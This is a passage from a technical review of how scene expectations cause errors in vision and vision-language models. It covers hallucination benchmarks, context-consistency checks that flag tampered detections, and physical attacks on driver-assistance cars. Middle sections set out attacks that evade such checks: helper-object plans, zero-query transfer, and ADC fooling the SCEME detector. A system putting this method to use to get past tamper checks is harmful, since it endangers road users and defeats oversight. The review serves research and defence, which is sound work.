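| MiniGPT-4 | 98.1% / 89.8% | 100% / 99.3% | 96.7% / 72.7% |

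The overall rates average 97.7%, and 98.7% on the real photographs, partly because each case gives the model many chances to fail. Wu and colleagues needed about 2.5 questions on average to produce an error, or an error rate of roughly 40% per question. If errors were independent, five such questions would produce at least one error in 92% of cases. The questions about position also add errors that have little to do with expectations.

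The second figures are therefore more informative, and they only partly support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models resist object removal better than insertion. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 fit that conclusion, but GPT-4V-Turbo and Claude 3 made the most errors about presence after removals.

An attacker who can't probe the target model may have to use pictures built for another model. Wu and colleagues tested whether this works by showing the other four models the odd-object pictures built from GPT-4V-Turbo's expectations. Compared with pictures built from each model's own expectations, these lowered the rate of errors about presence from 75.5% to 66.5% for Gemini, from 87.4% to 70.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 89.8% to 61.8% for MiniGPT-4, and hardly changed it for Claude 3. Tailoring the pictures to the target model seems to help, but most of the effect remains without it.

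### The same question before and after an edit

A model that answers "yes" when asked about an erased object may just tend to answer "yes". *BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) therefore asks each question twice, about the original photograph and about a version without the object. It uses 1,727 edited versions of the 500 photographs in POPE. For each version, software outlined every object of one kind, erased them and filled in the gaps. People then retouched any images where traces remained, such as a shadow or a cat's tail, that would hint at the erased object.

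A model that uses the picture should switch its answer from "yes" to "no". Moon and colleagues call the share of pairs in which a model does this *true understanding*.

| Model | "Yes", then "no" (correct) | "Yes" both times | "No" both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 52.7% | 31.2% | 15.7% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.5% | 51.3% | 14.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.6% | 61.3% | 6.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 24.6% | 72.1% | 3.3% |
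| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.3% | 72.0% | 3.5% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.1% | 84.4% | 4.2% |

In the few remaining pairs, the model was wrong both times. Ordinary accuracy hides the problem. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74.9% of the dataset's questions correctly, but only 24.3% of the pairs.

A general tendency to answer "yes" explains only part of this. The published totals imply that LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "yes" for about 34% of all the absent objects it was asked about, compared with 72% of the erased ones. For Shikra the figures are 12% and 32%, and the other four models show the same pattern. The scene prior is a good candidate for explaining the difference, because the erased objects had been in the scene and presumably suited it. Traces of the original objects are another. Moon and colleagues show sample pictures in which a separate detector no longer found the erased objects. But CLIP's score for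 the match between the region and the object's name fell only from 53.7 to 47.9, which could mean that some traces remained or that CLIP was responding to the surroundings.

Only 5 to 7% of the models' answers about objects that Moon and colleagues hadn't edited changed from right to wrong or the reverse, so the edits didn't disrupt the models' answers in general.

### Newer models

The models in *AUTOHALLUSION* and *BEAF* date from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun either test, but the odd and erased objects in DO-Bench allow a rough comparison with newer models. LLaVA-1.5-7B, from the older generation, found 37.5% of the odd objects and still reported about 62% of the erased ones. GPT-5.2 found about 80% of the odd objects and reported between 3% and 7% of the erased ones. Gemini 3 Flash found more of the odd objects than GPT-5.2 but also reported more of the erased ones,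 about 15 to 17%. The rates for erased objects are calculated from the published scores, which are slightly inconsistent for the newer models. The error rates would probably be lower without the benchmark's misleading statements. The best models now resist such edits much better than those of 2024 did, but they still make both kinds of error.

### Is the scene prior the cause?

Editing a photograph can leave visible traces, which could make the scene's effect look either larger or smaller than it is. Wu and colleagues admit that their insertions look obviously handmade, because the program cut each object out of its background and pasted it in without blending. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the sharp edges around a pasted object may be unlike anything in the training photographs and so confuse a detector. Merlo and colleagues, by contrast, found that models named objects slightly more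 accurately after an image generator had redrawn them, and suggest that faint traces of editing may make an object stand out.

The most useful evidence in *AUTOHALLUSION* is a smaller experiment with GPT-4V-Turbo that varied how well the pasted object suited the scene. The program pasted every object in the same crude way.

| Pasted object | Overall success | Wrong about presence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be odd | 96.0% | 62.0% |
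| Chosen at random | 98.5% | 50.5% |
| Chosen to fit | 93.0% | 27.5% |

The overall success rate barely depends on whether the pasted object fits the scene, so it provides almost no evidence about the scene prior. But the model was wrong about the presence of objects that didn't fit more than twice as often as about objects that did, and pasting alone can't explain that 34.5-point difference.

An object's size also affects how often models make errors about it. When Wu and colleagues enlarged out-of-place objects from 100 to 400 pixels across, in images 1,024 pixels wide, errors about whether the objects were present fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. Even at 400 pixels, GPT-4V-Turbo made more errors about out-of-place objects than about 200-pixel objects that fit the scene.

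The comparison has a weakness, however, because the 27.5% may underestimate how often the model overlooks an object that fits the scene. The model can answer "yes" about a stapler pasted into an office without having seen it, either because the office already contained another stapler or because the model assumes that it did. An answer based on that assumption still reflects the scene prior. Asking the same question before pasting in the stapler would reveal these cases.

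Wang and colleagues scored how visible each removal was, from changes in brightness and along the edges, and compared the scores with the number of false reports of the erased object. More visible editing didn't produce more false reports in the ten open models tested, where the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.04 and none was statistically significant. Their odd objects have no editing seams, because the image generator drew them together with the rest of the scene. But the benchmark has no matching set of fitting objects in the same positions, so it's unclear how often models missed the odd objects because they didn't fit the scene.

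### Misses that depend on location

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for caution. The study tested detectors that search for whatever a text prompt describes. It started with 179 photographs of roads with something lying on them. An image generator replaced each object with strange new ones, using prompts that combined up to four random nouns into a "hybrid". Removing failed attempts left 3,539 pictures.

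With the prompt "object on the street", Grounding DINO missed 9.5% of the original objects and 26.4% of the generated ones. The miss rate for generated objects depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It was 16.4% with "object" alone and 54.3% with "something on the street".

Mütze and colleagues then made three more sets of pictures, with new objects in the same places. The scenes that produced the most misses in one set also did so in the others, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. The correlations with misses of the real objects were lower, at 0.44 to 0.61.

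The earlier misses could have depended on the scene as a whole or on the object's position in it. To tell these apart, the researchers made 2,000 copies of each of several scenes, with random objects at random points on the road. The misses clustered in patches, so that Grounding DINO often missed objects in parts of scenes that had seemed easy and nearly always found them in parts of scenes that had seemed hard. The clusters remained when every object was a "robot". They moved when the researchers changed the detector or the prompt, so they aren't just places where anything would be hard to see.

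Mütze and colleagues conclude that location matters more than an object's meaning. Their evidence that location matters is strong for unusual objects on roads, but the comparison with meaning is weaker. Every generated object was meant to be strange, and the study didn't put ordinary objects, such as traffic cones, in the same places, so it can't show how much a poor fit contributes. Even the robots differed from one another, because the generator drew each one to suit its surroundings. The experiment also fixed the size of the area to be filled in, so an object far down the road would be implausibly large in real life.

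Position could still confound a measurement of the scene prior. If an experimenter pastes odd objects onto the road and compares them with ordinary objects on the pavement, the model might miss the odd objects because it has a blind spot there, rather than because they don't fit the scene.

### What a clean test needs

The first control is to paste the same object into a scene where it fits. Comparing a cooking pot in an office with a stapler in that office isn't enough, because one may be easier to recognise than the other. Comparing the pot in an office with the pot in a kitchen isn't enough either, because offices may be more cluttered. Pasting both objects into both scenes solves the two problems together. If $m$ is the rate at which a model misses an object, the average effect of a poor fit is

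$$E=\tfrac12\Big[(m_{\text{pot, office}}-m_{\text{pot, kitchen}})+(m_{\text{stapler, kitchen}}-m_{\text{stapler, office}})\Big].$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misses the pot in 40% of offices and 15% of kitchens, and the stapler in 35% of kitchens and 30% of offices. Then $E$ is (25 + 5)/2 = 15 points. Comparing the two objects only in offices would give 10 points, and comparing the two scenes only for the pot would give 25. Any constant difficulty of the objects, the scenes or the pasting cancels out in $E$, but a mismatch specific to one pairing, such as a pot lit from the wrong side, does not.

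The second control is to move the object within each scene and average the results over the positions, or to use matching positions in both scenes. This prevents a blind spot from being mistaken for a poor fit between the object and the scene.

The third is a neutral patch of the same size in the same place. It matters most for effects at a distance. If the cup in the living room also disappears when a plain grey shape replaces the elephant, the elephant's identity isn't the cause. Rosenfeld and colleagues didn't try this. Mütze and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, to test whether a detector responds to the edit rather than the object. With the prompt "object on the street", Grounding DINO reported 175 of 179 white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones. Sharp edges might explain this, but a person might also call a white oval on a road an object. Pieces of road copied from elsewhere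 in the picture have edges too, and the detector reported only 1 of 16. It reported none of 21 spots where the generator had erased an object and filled in road. In these small samples, edges alone seldom triggered a detection.

A related control is to paste an object back exactly where it came from. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) used this control in a test where models had to find the object that didn't match other views of the same scene. The models did no better with an object pasted back unchanged than with an unedited picture, so the traces of editing didn't reveal the answer.

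None of the insertion studies in this section used all three of the main controls:

| Study | Fitting objects edited the same way | Object moved | Neutral patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Only copies within one photograph | Yes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, for GPT-4V-Turbo | No | No |
| Merlo and colleagues | Yes | No | No, but redrew the original object |
| Mütze and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, in small tests |

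Wu et al. and Merlo et al. also used different objects for the cases where the object fits the scene and the cases where it doesn't, so neither study has the crossed design above. For image classifiers, the graded composites described earlier come closer to that design because they place the same cut-outs in many scenes.

Studies can also avoid editing altogether. Li and colleagues used unedited photographs and changed the question instead. Merlo and colleagues report that the fit between object and scene also affected naming in the unedited VISIONS photographs, which show a fitting or an unfitting object on the left or right of a room. This result and the 34.5-point difference in *AUTOHALLUSION* make it likely that the scene prior causes a fair share of the errors that insertions produce, although a much smaller share than one might infer from success rates near 100%.

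Larger tests could draw on *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025), a collection of photographs in which a generator has replaced one object. It labels 73,929 of them as in or out of context, according to whether the new object's location and size make sense and whether it belongs with the other objects in the scene. Fitting and unfitting objects have gone through the same kind of editing. However, the labels come from three VLMs, and only unanimous labels were kept. If the models overlook an odd object or mistake it for something more likely, the picture may get the wrong label or none, and this is most likely to happen with the pictures that fool VLMs most thoroughly.

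## Attacks that keep the scene plausible, and checks for implausible scenes

An imperceptible adversarial perturbation can make a detector report a boat where a photograph shows a crosswalk. A *context-consistency check* uses the scene prior to flag possible tampering when detected objects rarely appear together, such as a boat and a stop sign. The attacker has corrupted the local evidence for one object, so the defender tests that evidence against the rest of the scene.

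### Checking the list of objects

The simplest check needs only a table of which labels share photographs. Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, build this *co-occurrence matrix* by counting. If $G(i,j)$ is the number of pairs of objects with labels $i$ and $j$ in the training photographs, dividing by the total of the row gives

$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{G(i,j)}{\sum_k G(i,k)}.$$

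They treat this as the probability of seeing label $j$ when label $i$ is present. But because each row has to sum to 1, it is actually the share of objects appearing with $i$ that have label $j$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that boats form 500 pairs with other objects: 298 with water, 200 with people and 2 with stop signs. The boat row is then 59.6%, 40% and 0.4%. The full table might look like this:

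| Given this object | Person | Crosswalk | Stop sign | Boat | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 29.4% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 40.6% |
| Crosswalk | 75.0% | – | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stop sign | 50.0% | 49.0% | – | 1.0% | 0% |
| Boat | 40.0% | 0% | 0.4% | – | 59.6% |
| Water | 57.7% | 0% | 0% | 42.3% | – |

A list passes the check if every pair on it appears together often enough. Cai and colleagues apply the threshold to the counts, but requiring every probability to exceed, say, 5% in both directions works in much the same way. A photograph of a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign passes because the lowest of its six probabilities is 10%. If an attacker changes "crosswalk" to "boat", the check flags the image because the probabilities for boat and stop sign are only 1% and 0.4%.

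This check doesn't account for the objects' positions or sizes. It also tests only pairs, so a list of three objects can pass even if the three have never appeared together in one photograph.

### Predicting each object from the rest

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, replaced the table with a language model that takes all the other objects into account at once. They divided each image into a three-by-three grid and wrote each object as a "word" that combines its label with its grid cell. This gives 180 words for PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object, and 720 for MSCOCO, which has 80 kinds. The words for one photograph form a "sentence", and the researchers trained a small language model, SCENE-BERT, to fill in hidden words in these sentences.

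To check a new image, the program hides one detected object at a time. SCENE-BERT predicts the hidden word from the others, and the program records the model's confidence in the word that the detector had reported. The lowest of these confidences is the score for the whole image:

$$c=\min_i f(w_i\mid \text{all the other words}).$$

For the list with the boat, the confidences might be 0.60 for the person, 0.02 for the boat and 0.01 for the stop sign. The score of 0.01 would fall below any reasonable threshold. The stop sign has the lowest confidence even though the attacker never touched it, so a low score can indicate that something is wrong without identifying the false label.

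Yin and colleagues tested the check on attacks that changed an object's label, hid an object or made the detector report an object that wasn't there. They measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen clean image scores higher than a randomly chosen attacked one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Photographs and detector | Changed label | Hidden object | Invented object |
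|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC, YOLO | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| MSCOCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| MSCOCO, YOLO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

SCENE-BERT was clearly better at detecting changed labels and invented objects than Feature Squeezing, a method that does not use context and compares the detector's outputs before and after simplifying the image. SCEME, an older system from the same group, was better than SCENE-BERT at detecting changed labels and hidden objects on VOC (0.93 and 0.95). But SCEME uses features from inside Faster R-CNN and works only with that detector, whereas SCENE-BERT needs only a list of labels and boxes.

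SCENE-BERT did little better than guessing on hidden objects in MSCOCO. These photographs contain 7.7 objects on average, compared with 2.3 in VOC, and removing one object from a long list usually leaves an ordinary list. This gap is serious because overlooking a pedestrian is among the worst mistakes a self-driving car can make.

SCENE-BERT also misses changes that suit the scene, such as a bus that becomes a car. Yin and colleagues argue that such changes do less harm, since a vehicle that mistakes a bus for a car will probably still avoid it. But some changes that suit the scene are more dangerous, such as a pedestrian on a street being relabelled as a fire hydrant. The attackers in these tests had full knowledge of the detector but did not try to evade the check.

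### Helper objects

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that makes the detector's other labels fit the false one. The attacker tries to make the detector give one *victim object* a chosen *target label*, and also changes the labels of other objects, called *helper objects*, to ones that often appear with the target. If the image has too few objects, the attacker can make the detector report phantom objects where there are none.

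In their example, the attacker wants a detector to label a bird as a table. In the co-occurrence matrix, 46% of the objects that appear with a table are chairs, so the *attack plan* includes making the detector label a second bird as a chair. It can also make the detector report a nonexistent chair, with a size and a distance from the table that are typical of real photographs.

The plan is only a list of labels and boxes that the attacker wants the detector to output. To carry it out, the attacker computes a perturbation $\delta$ in many small steps,

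$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big[\nabla_\delta\,L(I+\delta;\,O')\big],$$

where $I$ is the image, $\alpha$ is the step size and the loss $L$ measures how far the detector's output is from the planned output $O'$. Each step nudges every pixel value in the direction that reduces the loss, while the total change stays within a fixed limit. This is ordinary training turned around, with the detector's weights fixed and the image changing.

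In a *transfer attack*, the attacker does this calculation on their own detectors and hopes the result also fools an unknown one. Cai and colleagues computed their perturbations on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 and tested them on six other detectors, including DETR. They started without helpers and added one at a time until the attack succeeded, using up to six queries to the victim detector. The table shows success rates averaged over the six detectors, with each colour value changed by at most 20 on a scale of 0 to 255.

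| Attack plan | VOC | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Victim object only | 28.9% | 18.6% |
| Helpers with random labels | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| Helpers that fit the target | 45.7% | 30.4% |

Comparing the first and last rows overstates the importance of context, because adding helpers also gave the attack extra attempts. The plans with random labels had those extra attempts too, so the benefit of a fitting scene is closer to 5 points on VOC and 2.5 on MSCOCO. This modest benefit probably comes from scene priors the detectors learned in training, because the detectors ran no explicit check in this study.

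### One attempt and no feedback

In the zero-query study by Cai and colleagues, the attacker's task is harder because the victim system now checks its list of detected objects against the co-occurrence matrix, and the attacker can't see any of the system's outputs. Many real systems are closed in this way, and repeated queries could expose an attacker. The attacker knows the matrix and has detectors to practise on, but doesn't know which detector the victim uses and submits only one image. The attack succeeds only if the victim object gets the target label and the whole list passes the check.

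With a single attempt, the attacker wants the plan that is most likely to work. Some changes are easier than others, so Cai and colleagues measured in advance how often a perturbation of a given strength could turn label $a$ into label $b$ on a practice detector. If $M(a,b)$ is that success rate and $T$ is the set of labels that appear often enough with the target, the new label for each remaining object is

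$$b^*=\underset{b\in T}{\arg\max}\;M(a,b).$$

In the street example, the target is "boat", and both "person" and "water" appear with it often enough. The person can stay, but the stop sign has to change. Suppose that, on the practice detector, perturbations turn a stop sign into "water" in 60% of attempts and into "person" in 35%, so the attacker chooses "water". If the attack works, the detector reports a person, a boat and water. The lowest probability on this list is 20%, compared with 10% for the true list, so the false list passes any threshold that the true list passes.

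The published procedure compares each helper's new label only with the target, not with the other helpers' labels. If the target is "person", which appears with nearly everything, the procedure could label one helper "horse" and another "TV monitor", and the attack could then fail the check.

The next table shows how often attacks both changed the label and passed the check, with the perturbation again limited to 20. "Known" means the attacker practised on the same detector (Faster R-CNN), and "unknown" is the average for three other detectors.

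| Attack plan | VOC, known | VOC, unknown | MSCOCO, known | MSCOCO, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 35.2% | 27.6% | 52.2% | 22.0% |
| Victim object only | 61.2% | 31.9% | 63.8% | 22.4% |
| Labels that fit the target | 87.4% | 47.0% | 76.0% | 29.2% |
| Fitting labels that are easiest to produce | 88.2% | 49.6% | 79.0% | 31.3% |

Cai and colleagues stress the gain over random labels, but a context check is bound to catch many of those labels because they often clash with one another. Compared with changing only the victim object, the best plan gained about 18 points on unknown VOC detectors and 9 on MSCOCO. It also depended on a fairly strong perturbation, and halving the limit from 20 to 10 cut its success rate on unknown VOC detectors from 49.6% to 26.3%.

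The second row shows that this particular check was weak. On the known VOC detector, 61.2% of attacks without helpers succeeded and passed the check, so it can't have stopped more than 39% of them.

Some attacks passed because the detector missed objects that could have clashed with others in the scene. Perturbing the whole image can make a detector miss objects it would otherwise report. In one example, an attack that used several queries was meant to turn a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person into boats. The detector reported two boats and missed the cat and the person, and Cai and colleagues counted this as a success.

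They acknowledge that a real attacker and defender would seldom share the same co-occurrence data, but this may not protect the defender much. Cai, Xie and colleagues compared the co-occurrence matrices of VOC and MSCOCO for the 20 labels the two datasets share and found an average correlation of 0.90 between matching rows, so an attacker could probably build a good enough matrix from any large collection of ordinary photographs.

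### Fooling a more detailed check

A defender could also check where objects are. In the street example, such a check might flag the "water" because it floats at head height, where the stop sign stood. But if the check is a neural network, the attacker can include it in the calculation. The group that built SCEME did this in *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021).

SCEME computes a *context profile*, a list of numbers that describes how each detected region relates to the other regions, the background and the whole scene. For each label, a small network learns to reproduce the profiles of clean images. If it reproduces a new profile badly, SCEME flags the image. The ADC attack has three steps:

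1. It perturbs the image until the detector reports the target label.
2. It adjusts the resulting context profiles until the small networks reproduce them well.
3. It perturbs the image further until the detector produces both the target label and the adjusted profiles.

Yin and colleagues compared this with an ordinary attack that carries out only the first step. The table shows the results for changed labels. The last column is the product of the other two.

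| Photographs and attack | Changed the label | Passed the check, if changed | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ordinary | 97.0% | 19.9% | 19% |
| VOC, ADC | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80% |
| MSCOCO, ordinary | 93.1% | 11.9% | 11% |
| MSCOCO, ADC | 86.9% | 83.7% | 73% |

Access to the real check mattered little. Attackers who trained their own copies of the detector and the check on similar photographs fooled the real detector and passed the real check in about 81% of cases on VOC.

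The attack produced helper objects even though no plan specified them. When the aim was to make the detector label a car as a TV monitor, the detector also began to label part of the car park as a table. The attack succeeded less often on photographs with more objects, perhaps because more labels then had to fit together. Crowded scenes may therefore give some protection against changed labels, although they make hidden objects harder for SCENE-BERT to detect.

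### Strict and loose checks

Every check needs a threshold, and a strict one rejects some genuine scenes. In the tests of ADC, Yin and colleagues set SCEME's threshold to flag 10% of clean images. SCEME then flagged 80% of the ordinary label changes on VOC but only 9.5% of the coordinated ones made with ADC, which is no higher than its rate for clean images.

The false alarms are a problem even if attackers are unsophisticated. Suppose a camera takes 10,000 pictures and an ordinary attack succeeds in 10 of them. At these rates, the check catches 8 attacks and raises 999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. A looser threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

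Some genuine scenes also produce the same list of objects as an attack. If a person tows a boat past a stop sign, a correct detector reports a person, a boat and a stop sign. The check flagged that same list when an attacker made the detector report a crosswalk as a boat. To accept the genuine scene, the defender has to lower the threshold below 0.4%, but that also lets the simple attack through, and the coordinated attack passes at either setting.

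The check favors the wrong answer for most of the errors in the earlier sections, because those errors make a scene look more normal. If a detector labels a sheep in a kitchen as a dog, the check accepts the wrong list of objects and would have flagged the correct one. The same happens when a model misses a train in an office. A defender who automatically replaced every improbable label with a likelier one would add a second scene prior on top of the detector's own. It's safer to treat an alarm as a reason to examine the image again, for example with a close crop of the object.

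### Newer detectors and vision-language models

The detectors in these studies could report only 20 or 80 kinds of object. VLMs and *open-vocabulary* detectors such as Grounding DINO have no such limit, so a fixed matrix doesn't cover everything they can report. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no attack that plans helper objects for either kind of model, so it's unclear how well the older results apply to them.

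Recent detectors may still have the underlying weakness. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) tested YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based RT-DETR, and found that their detections depended partly on pixels outside the object's box. It concluded that an attacker can deceive a detector without covering the object. Some recent attacks on open-vocabulary detectors don't rely on a plausible scene. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), for instance, plants a hidden weakness in Grounding DINO.

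The closest recent attack on VLMs hides one object while keeping the description of the scene coherent. In *Do Not Leave a Gap*, Guesmi and Shafique (2026) argue that when earlier attacks suppressed the information from an object's region, the language model filled the gap with things that weren't there. Their perturbation instead makes the image encoder's vectors for the region resemble those for the background. The attack requires full access to the encoder.

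Guesmi and Shafique tested their attack on three older VLMs. On ImageNet photographs, it made InstructBLIP stop mentioning the target object in 92% of cases, and the new captions kept 81% of the objects in the original ones. An earlier suppression method hid the target equally well (93%) but kept only 57% of the objects. The new attack also appeared to cause fewer hallucinations, with 19% of the mentioned objects hallucinated, compared with 43% for the earlier method. However, the published rates for kept and hallucinated objects add up to exactly 100% in 23 of 24 comparisons. The definitions of the two rates don't require this, so the hallucination rate may not be an independent measurement.

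In one of Guesmi and Shafique's examples, the attack hid an object on a coral reef, and the model reported a sea urchin in its place. A context check would probably accept that caption, but they didn't test one.

An attacker can also exploit scene expectations without changing any pixels, by naming an absent object that fits the scene in the prompt. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) chooses absent objects for testing VLMs by summing each candidate's PMI with all the objects in the image. The candidates with the highest totals fit the whole scene best. This resembles choosing a target label that fits the scene when altering an image.

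Among defenses, the closest successors to SCENE-BERT look for unusual driving scenes, whether or not anyone has tampered with the image. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines an open-vocabulary detector with a language model that flags familiar objects in unusual contexts. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes a prompt asking GPT-4o whether each object is common to see while driving. In one sample result, a pedestrian with a bright green balloon is classed as an anomaly, which may justify slowing the car but would be weak evidence of an attack.

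Language models can also be inconsistent in classifying scenes as normal or abnormal. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), changing the order of scene elements in the prompt reversed the model's answer in two examples. SCENE-BERT avoids this sensitivity to order because it always lists objects by their position in the image.

Another recent defence, described in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), examines the model's responses instead of the scene. It measures how strongly an image matches many general prompts, how these matches relate to one another and how stable they are when the image changes slightly. A small classifier then uses these measurements to separate clean images from attacked ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that it still works well on kinds of attack it was not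 trained on.

This method might raise fewer false alarms about boats on trailers, since it doesn't depend directly on which objects belong together. But an unusual scene could also produce an unusual pattern of matches. STRANGE-Bench, from *Stranger Things* (2026), contains combinations of objects that are absent from natural image collections, so it could be used to measure how often such a detector mistakes unusual scenes for tampered ones.

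## Manipulating the physical scene in front of a camera

Someone who arranges a real place can't control every pixel the way someone editing a photograph can, because the angle, distance and light depend on where the camera goes and when. A moving machine also takes many pictures, so one mistake may have no consequences. But it may lead to more mistakes, because a robot that turns the wrong way gets a different view in its next picture and acts on that.

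*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots and vehicles that large AI models help to control, using 58 attack records collected up to August 2026. Attacks on perception were among the most studied, but Liu and colleagues judge the real-world tests of these attacks to be weaker than the digital ones.

### Signs that are read correctly and scenes that are misread

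Liu and colleagues sort attacks by the first point at which the attacker makes the robot's information untrustworthy, not by the harm that follows. For example, a robot might put a banana in the wrong basket because it read a note on the table correctly but wrongly treated it as an order. Better vision wouldn't prevent that, because the camera and the reading both worked. The robot might also misplace the banana because a printed pattern corrupted what it saw, in which case it needs better vision.

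*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on similar robots and also classifies each risk by where it starts, but its categories are broader. One covers everything a single robot does from perception to movement, so it would probably include both the note and the pattern.

Scene priors don't fit neatly into either of Liu and colleagues' categories. If someone leads a sheep into a kitchen, the scene contains no instructions and the camera records it accurately. The error comes from the model's learned expectations about kitchens. Physical manipulations are therefore easier to compare in three groups: those that exploit expectations about scenes, those that exploit a model's tendency to follow visible text, and those that use image features to draw its attention.

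### Projected people and road signs

In the best-known road tests, described in *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used false objects to fool two commercial driver-assistance systems. These were a Tesla Model X running Autopilot and the Mobileye 630, which alerts drivers to road signs. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of a road when a stop sign appeared briefly in an advertisement on a digital billboard. The Mobileye device issued false notifications about projected and displayed signs. The attacks required no knowledge of the software, only a cheap projector or control of a roadside screen. The projections worked at night, when they were visible, according to Machine Learning Times' *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

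The pedestrian was a hallucinated object, like the sheep on the empty hills, but here the local evidence was false rather than missing, because the road did show a picture of a pedestrian. The billboard is harder to classify. The Tesla identified the stop sign correctly but didn't distinguish a sign in an advertisement from one that directs traffic. This resembles the case of the note on the table.

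A pedestrian on a road fits the scene, so the scene prior may have helped the deception. The researchers would have had to project the same figure in places where pedestrians are more and less likely to test this. The road signs they projected onto trees and other surfaces suggest the opposite problem, because a system that accepts a speed limit sign on a tree is giving the surroundings too little weight.

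Nassi and colleagues propose a defence that makes more use of a detected object's surroundings. Four small networks assess the object's context, reflected light, surface and apparent depth, and the system combines their outputs. In the researchers' tests, using only camera input, it had a true-positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives.

They suspect that the Tesla braked because of a "better safe than sorry" policy of responding to objects the camera detects, even if radar and ultrasonic sensors find nothing. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a study of face recognition, attributes the same results to the loss of depth information during sensing. Neither explanation involves a scene prior.

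In a later experiment, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of two small research vehicles, which then steered far from their normal course. This supports the general idea but doesn't repeat the Tesla result. The vehicles moved at 1 to 2 metres per second under controlled light, with one camera and no defences. Their network had learned to follow lane lines, and it followed the projected ones. It received only the lower half of each picture, mostly road surface, so it had little of the wider scene to form expectations from.

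*PHANTOM* (2025) tested illusions that depend on perspective, but only in a driving simulator. The illusions succeeded every time at 7 to 8 metres in sunny and cloudy conditions, and 50 to 100% of the time at 4 to 7 metres in the evening and at night. The paper describes the effect of lighting as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate as low as 50%. The distances also differed, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the drop is due to lighting.

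### A photograph of the road

In March 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober published a video in which a Tesla drove through a wall printed with a photograph of the road ahead. The car was using an older version of Autopilot, according to PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025). Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* reports that a Lexus-based prototype with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected the wall and stopped.

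Viewers disputed the test. Futurism reports that critics thought Rober should have used Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software, and that Autopilot switched itself off 17 video frames before the impact. Seventeen frames is less than a second at ordinary frame rates, so the switch-off doesn't explain why the car hadn't braked earlier.

Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, then built his own wall and tested a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving engaged. According to InsideEVs, the car didn't detect the wall, and he had to brake in every run. His test answers the objection about the software and is an independent, though informal, repeat. The Model Y had Tesla's previous-generation computer and slightly outdated software, so newer cars might not fail the same way.

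A wall printed with a picture of the road ahead is probably the best candidate for a physical attack on a scene prior, because such walls are so rare that the prior can outweigh visible flaws in the print. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior odds are a million to 1 for an open road. If small flaws in the print favour the wall by 1,000 to 1, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 for an open road, and the car drives on. If lidar then detects a flat surface, and this favours the wall by 10 million to 1, the odds become 10,000 to 1 for the wall.

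This calculation shows that a prior could have caused the crash, but the software might also have missed a plain white wall. Testing the same software on a plain wall, and on a picture of a road that didn't match the surroundings, would help to separate these explanations. The lidar car's result doesn't separate them, because it shows only that measuring depth helps.

### Solid decoys

A decoy is a solid imitation, so depth measurements don't expose it as easily as they expose a picture. Rober's video included a simple example, a mannequin standing in the road. The lidar car stopped for it in clear conditions, rain and fog, while the Tesla on Autopilot struggled to detect it in the bad weather.

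Stopping was the right response because a car should stop for anything shaped like a person, so the test measures missed obstacles more than successful deception. Rain and fog increase the influence of a scene prior, but they also make any object harder to see. The mannequin stood in the road each time, so the test never varied how well it fit the scene. An informative test would put the same mannequin at a crossing and somewhere pedestrians rarely go, at the same distances and in the same light.

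### Text that a model obeys

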